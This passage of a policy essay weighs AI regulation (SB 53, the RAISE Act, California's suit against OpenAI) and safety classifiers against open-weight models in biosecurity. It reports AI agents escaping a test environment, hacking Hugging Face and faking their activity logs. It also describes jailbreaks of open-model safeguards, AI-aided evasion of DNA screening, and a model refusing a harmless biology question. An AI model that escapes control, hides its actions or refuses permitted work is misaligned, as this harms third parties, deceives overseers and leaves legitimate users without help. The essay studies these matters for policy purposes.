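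SB 53 faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. KQED explained that the law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion arguably does not apply, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring its models' skill at hacking. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, but the state would still have had to find that this deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the law covers an attack by hundreds of agents on another company should not depend on such a fine reading. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill would have covered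 the incident.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, raised doubts about the rest of the law, saying it was unclear whether anyone was complying. In response to criticism of the reporting rules, the Office of Emergency Services said SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

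### The missing federal law

As of September 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 seeking to take control of AI regulation from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later anyway. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override state law, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

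A federal law that pre-empted the states' rules could strengthen or weaken public protection, depending on what it required. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, which would cover the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until a federal body exists to regulate it.

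Both states have prepared for a milder outcome. They can accept an incident report made under a federal rule instead of their own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict.

### Weak promises

The most serious criticism is that a company can comply by promising little. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year running its models, and classifiers account for 1% of that. Removing them, as Amodei fears companies will, would save $20 million a year, far more than a single penalty. But the company can legally avoid any penalty by revising its framework to drop the classifiers and publishing a justification within 30 days.

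SB 53 therefore lets a company remove its safeguards, but a large company must do so publicly if its framework mentions them. Customers, journalists and competitors can then react, and a company that sells to hospitals or governments may lose more money from that reaction than the classifiers cost. The disclosure requirement puts little pressure on a company whose customers don't care about the safeguards.

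Critics also expect companies to weaken their voluntary promises once those promises become legally binding, because lawyers will advise against any commitment the state could enforce. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar promises.

The timing is consistent with the criticism but does not prove it. Competition gave all four companies another reason to retreat, and Anthropic had already separated its legal obligations from its voluntary policy. Under that policy, Anthropic will use other documents to address legal requirements that "exceed or differ from what the RSP covers". A company can use this separation to keep its ambitious goals in a voluntary policy that the state cannot easily enforce. It still can't lie about those goals,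 because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 is in one respect broader than the company's own rewritten policy. It covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which are among the policy's core threats.

### Flexibility, evidence and whistleblowers

Defenders reply that detailed rules would soon become outdated, and the history of classifiers supports this. If lawmakers had required separate input and output classifiers in early 2025, they would have fixed in law a design that Anthropic replaced within a year. A performance target would leave more room for designs to change, but regulators would need a test that companies could not simply train their classifiers to pass.

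A second criticism is that paperwork replaces safety work. Staff who write summaries for three regulators have less time to test models, and complete paperwork can make an untested safeguard look sound. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, says the law formalises what it and many other frontier developers already do. That answers the complaint about cost, but it also implies that the law changes little at companies that were already trying to make their models safe.

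The benefit should be greater at other developers. Before SB 53, no rule required a large developer to publish anything. Now it has to state its thresholds, so outsiders can compare them with its competitors' and ask why they differ. Requiring evidence also matters because developers rarely disclose it voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed its classifier failure in August partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards.

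Whistleblower protection may prove the most useful part of California's SB 53. The people most likely to know that a classifier is off, or that a published claim is false, work at the company. The law gives some of them a legal route to report to the attorney general. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. New York left such protection out of the RAISE Act, which is hard to justify because that law depends on companies describing themselves honestly.

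Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must provide only a basic report on each model and notice of critical incidents. This largely answers some critics' argument that these laws help large firms by burdening smaller rivals with compliance work. Large firms may still benefit, because developers must explain in their frameworks how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the biggest companies have the most influence over that consensus.

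The criticism that lawmakers give biology too much weight applies more to the damage threshold than to the risks the laws cover. Both states list cyberattacks and loss of control alongside weapons, but a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage suits a pandemic, which can pass it in a single event, better than it suits the smaller and more frequent failures of 2026. Lowering the threshold for incident reports, but not for safety frameworks, would give regulators early warnings without forcing companies to plan for every minor harm.

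### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that the law should focus on frontier companies rather than individual models. They would identify those companies by a feature such as spending on AI research, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, and the relationship between the two changes over time. They also point out that some risks come from a company's conduct as a whole, including its security and its use of models it never releases.

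A fixed computing threshold can miss capable models as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today will need only a quarter as much in two years. It will then fall below the American threshold without being any safer. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

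The events of 2026 support the point about conduct. A law that covered only finished models would not address the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model and a badly secured test environment, or the imagined classifier failure, which is a fault in a company's operations.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already partly follow this approach, since they use a company's revenue to decide who has the main duties and cover its internal use of models. But revenue is a weaker test than research spending, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would escape those duties, however capable its model. Research spending is harder to measure from outside, though, and a company could try to divide it among partners.

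Neither test covers every biological risk. Both state laws apply only to models designed for general use, so they do not cover a specialised protein-design tool unless someone builds it from a frontier model. A company-based rule would not cover the tool either if a university or small firm developed it. Those developers may need a separate rule based on what their tools can do.

### California's suit against OpenAI

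On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The case therefore tests liability under laws that apply to any business, regardless of what its safety framework promises.

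Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says the company missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

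The suit overlaps with compliance-based regulation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But besides penalties, he is asking for a court order, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework.

The case also shows that regulating through disclosure is hard when a company withholds information. California claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Fifteen states had already joined a coalition demanding answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

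Other plaintiffs are testing different legal theories. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes a suit that treats ChatGPT as a defective product and names the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Four days before California sued, nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits cite unauthorised actions by AI agents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

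If California wins, developers will have a duty of care that they did not write and cannot remove by revising a document. That would correct the main weakness of SB 53. If the state loses, the narrow definitions in the frontier laws will matter much more.

Even a strong precedent would apply only partly to biological weapons. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion and OpenAI could trace it to its own agents, but investigators might never connect an outbreak to a conversation with a chatbot. No developer could pay for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, so the threat of damages would not reflect the full harm. For this risk, a court order requiring better safeguards in advance would be far more valuable than compensation.

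## What classifiers achieve when open-weight models exist

The sixth assumption is that someone blocked by a classifier cannot get the same help elsewhere. Open-weight models put this in doubt, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that the developer loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

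A classifier, even one that nobody could jailbreak, denies an attacker useful help only while no unguarded model is equally useful for the attacker's purpose. Whether an unguarded model is as useful depends on that purpose. Someone who wants a known pathogen needs a model that is good enough and may gain little from a better one, while a team designing a new weapon may want the best model available.

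### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other help, while absolute risk is the total. If the yearly chance of a major attack is 1.1% with a model on the market and 1.0% without it, the absolute risk is 1.1% and the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, which is the most a classifier on that model can remove.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk the central test for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked analysts to name a threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence that open models add to the danger. They found that research at the time was not good enough to establish a marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, including biological weapons.

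OpenAI reasoned this way when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, training it on tasks related to creating biological threats and letting it browse the web. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level for biology. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open models people could already download.

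The weakness of this test is that the baseline moves. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 10% to the existing risk. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have multiplied the absolute risk by about 2.6. Anthropic avoids this in its novel-weapons threshold by comparing new models with those of 2023, and California's law does not let a company excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that another chatbot would give it too. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether society needs more protection. But to judge what one company's classifier prevents, we have to compare it with whatever else an attacker can use today.

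### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each major open model on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to their best internal models may be longer.

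Open models lag further in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lagged by 6 to 7 months. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks.

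A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind it in a particular field. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% in a cyber evaluation in which the top American models averaged 76.2%.

Nobody has published an equally careful estimate for biology. The closest is from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of a closed model released six months earlier. CAISI measured cyber skill separately but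 not biological skill. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

| What was measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka, December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Overall ability (CAISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cyber (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber (Barry, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
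| Cyber and biology (SaferAI, 2026) | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" |

The gap between open and closed models in biology may differ from the general gap, partly because developers compete on public benchmarks and may tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. If the same is true in biology, open models are less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

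Closed frontier models also improve at a different rate in biology than they do overall. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. When closed models stop improving in a field, open-weight models catch up in that field, regardless of how scores change on the general index.

Finally, a gap in test scores does not measure the gap in practical help. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such tests fall short of estimating real danger. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) revisits the 2025 laboratory trial, in which the models often gave novices wrong advice, and finds that models from 2026 were more accurate. If a single wrong answer makes a novice's project fail, a model can go from nearly useless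 to useful in one generation, and an open model will do the same some months later.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Even if open models were ten months behind, one would have caught up by about March 2026, so whatever help Opus 4 could give a novice is probably now available without a classifier. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons. A gap of three to ten months would put an equivalent open model between December 2026 and July 2027. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has already caught up with Claude Fable 5.1, which also dates from September 2026.

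Meanwhile, the burden falls on legitimate users. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two researchers asked several models how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open models answered, and two of their answers, one of which cost five cents, earned a higher mark than the older Claude Opus 5's. This was a single question, marked by the biologist who wrote it, but on that question the block withheld an answer only from Anthropic's customer.

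### Whether delay is worth having

Supporters of classifiers reply that even a short delay is valuable. The delay also applies to each new advance, so as long as closed models keep improving and open ones stay several months behind, attackers remain several months behind the frontier.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much classifiers on closed models reduce risk. Suppose the risk from an unguarded frontier model doubles every d months, the classifiers never fail, and attackers use the best open model, which is g months behind the frontier. The classifiers then reduce the risk at any moment by a fraction 1 − 2^(−g/d).

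| Gap | Risk doubles every 12 months | Risk doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 29% |
| 7 months | 33% | 55% |
| 10 months | 44% | 69% |

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by three months and risk doubles every year, even perfect classifiers remove only about a sixth of the risk from AI. That reduction may still justify safeguards that add about 1% to computing costs, but not if they also shut virologists out of the best model.

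Delay is worth more if defenders use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months later, anyone could get comparable cyber capabilities from GLM-5.3.

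People disagree about how much harm those five months prevented. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". After many critical software flaws became known in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert also stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

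Delay helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines, but nobody can vaccinate people against a pathogen that does not exist yet. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, longer than any of the gaps above. A head start of three to ten months is enough to buy respirators or fix the screening software at DNA companies, but too short to build a new vaccine industry, so the argument from delay depends on governments having started already.

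### Whether the strongest model matters most

Another reply is that the most capable models give the most dangerous help, so guarding the few at the frontier removes the worst of the risk. If Claude Fable 5 offered biological help available nowhere else, as Anthropic wrote in August, its classifier made a large difference at the time. But an open model had overtaken Fable 5 on Raschka's general index by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Unless open models' ability in biology lags well behind their general ability, that advantage lasted about five months.

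The reply works best for novel weapons. A well-funded team that wants to replace a rare specialist may find that no open model can do so, and using a model one generation behind could decide whether the project succeeds. The reply works less well for known pathogens, because the amount of help a novice needs depends on the task and does not increase as frontier models improve. Once an open model provides enough help, a better model behind a classifier adds speed and reliability at most. Classifiers seem to resist novices best, but an older open model is also most likely to be enough for novices. Trained teams have the most to gain from the frontier model, and they are also better at getting past a classifier.

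### Whether other developers follow

The third reply is that norms spread. If American companies treat certain abilities as dangerous, Chinese developers of open models may come to do the same, and there are signs of this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Z.ai also held back the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot went further by measuring and deliberately reducing its model's ability to write working exploits before it published the weights, as Maier describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

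These steps are small compared with a gap of months. Moonshot published its weights eleven days after announcing the model, and Z.ai's delay lasted weeks. Z.ai had also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. After Moonshot had trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro's skills, the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

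All of these measures concern hacking, where Chinese companies have an obvious interest in protecting their own software. China has as much reason as any country to fear a pandemic, so a similar norm in biology is plausible, but GLM-5.2's complete lack of refusals is evidence that it was not yet established by mid-2026. Every developer near the frontier would also have to adopt the norm, because one careless open-weight release is permanent, whereas a company can keep correcting a closed model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to 57% within about a month, long after its release.

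### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The most promising safeguard for open-weight models is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. A little retraining undoes refusal training, because the knowledge is still in the network. A model that was not trained on a subject has no such knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to train it on that subject from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the filtering of training data on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers screened the text first with a list of suspicious terms, then with a classifier that checked the documents the list had flagged. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps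 of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

That resistance is large compared with that of other safeguards but small in absolute terms. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the longest of these attacks needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A single data-centre chip sustaining 10^14 operations a second would finish in about a day and a half. The attack would take more computation on a much larger model. The main obstacles for an attacker are collecting the text and knowing how to train a model, which would stop many novices but not a competent team.

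A second limit of filtering is that filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, as *Deep Ignorance* found. Modern models routinely search the web, so a filtered model that finds the right papers could recover some of what the filter removed. Filtering also deprives vaccine researchers of useful knowledge, and granting them an exemption would not restore it, because the model never learned it.

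Later work has extended the method to specialised biological models, which state laws on frontier AI mostly do not cover. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering protein models removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that the effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. This weakens the argument of some developers of such models, who have cited filtering as a reason that publishing the weights is safe.

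### Making attacks fail

The rival strategy is to make attacks harder to carry out and less damaging, on the assumption that capable models will spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for this approach, which they call resilience, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

They argue that a request for a persuasive email does not show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so a model can prevent the fraud only by refusing many honest requests. The mail system that delivers the message has far more information about the sender and the recipients. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should sit downstream of the model, where the harmful act takes place. They add that restricting who may have powerful models gets harder as training gets cheaper, and concentrates the technology in a few companies whose failure would expose everyone.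 Resilience avoids the open-weight problem, because a defence against the attack itself works whichever model the attacker used.

In biology, the best place to stop an attacker downstream of the model is the sale of synthetic DNA, because even an attacker with an open model has to get the material from somewhere. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who is buying. But not every seller screens carefully, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't. In the MIT study that Amodei cites, nearly all the sellers filled a dangerous order.

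AI can also help people get around screening. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After a patch, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Models can also give advice on evasion. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests for such advice. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and the versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout. Open-weight models have no classifiers, and users can remove their refusals, so screening companies have to assume that people trying to evade screening have competent advice.

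Screening rules have been slow to arrive in the United States and Europe. In 2024 the White House published a framework that would require researchers to buy from companies that screen, but only if the researchers had federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Early in 2026, senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require sellers to screen. The European Commission proposed a similar duty in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act, for sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since 2024.

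Other defences work after an attack has begun. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater and patient samples. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means the response starts with one-sixteenth as many cases. Good respirators and air-cleaning equipment protect against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified, so governments can buy them in advance. Researchers need to identify the pathogen before they can develop a vaccine for it, so the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations aims to develop one within 100 days, less than a third of the time COVID-19 vaccines took.

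Amodei expects less from these defences than from prevention, and the funding record supports his pessimism. In August 2025, even after a pandemic that had cost the world trillions of dollars, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Kapoor and Narayanan's email example also makes their case look stronger than it is, because mail providers already had filters and a commercial reason to improve them, while companies earn little by preventing a pandemic that may not come.

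The time that classifiers gain is useful only if defences such as DNA screening and respirators are put in place, so the slowness of building those defences is not a reason to prefer classifiers. Screening and respirators would also help against attackers who never use AI, and respirators would help against natural outbreaks. If a government required every DNA seller to screen its orders, it would hinder users of open models, which classifiers at Anthropic or OpenAI cannot do.
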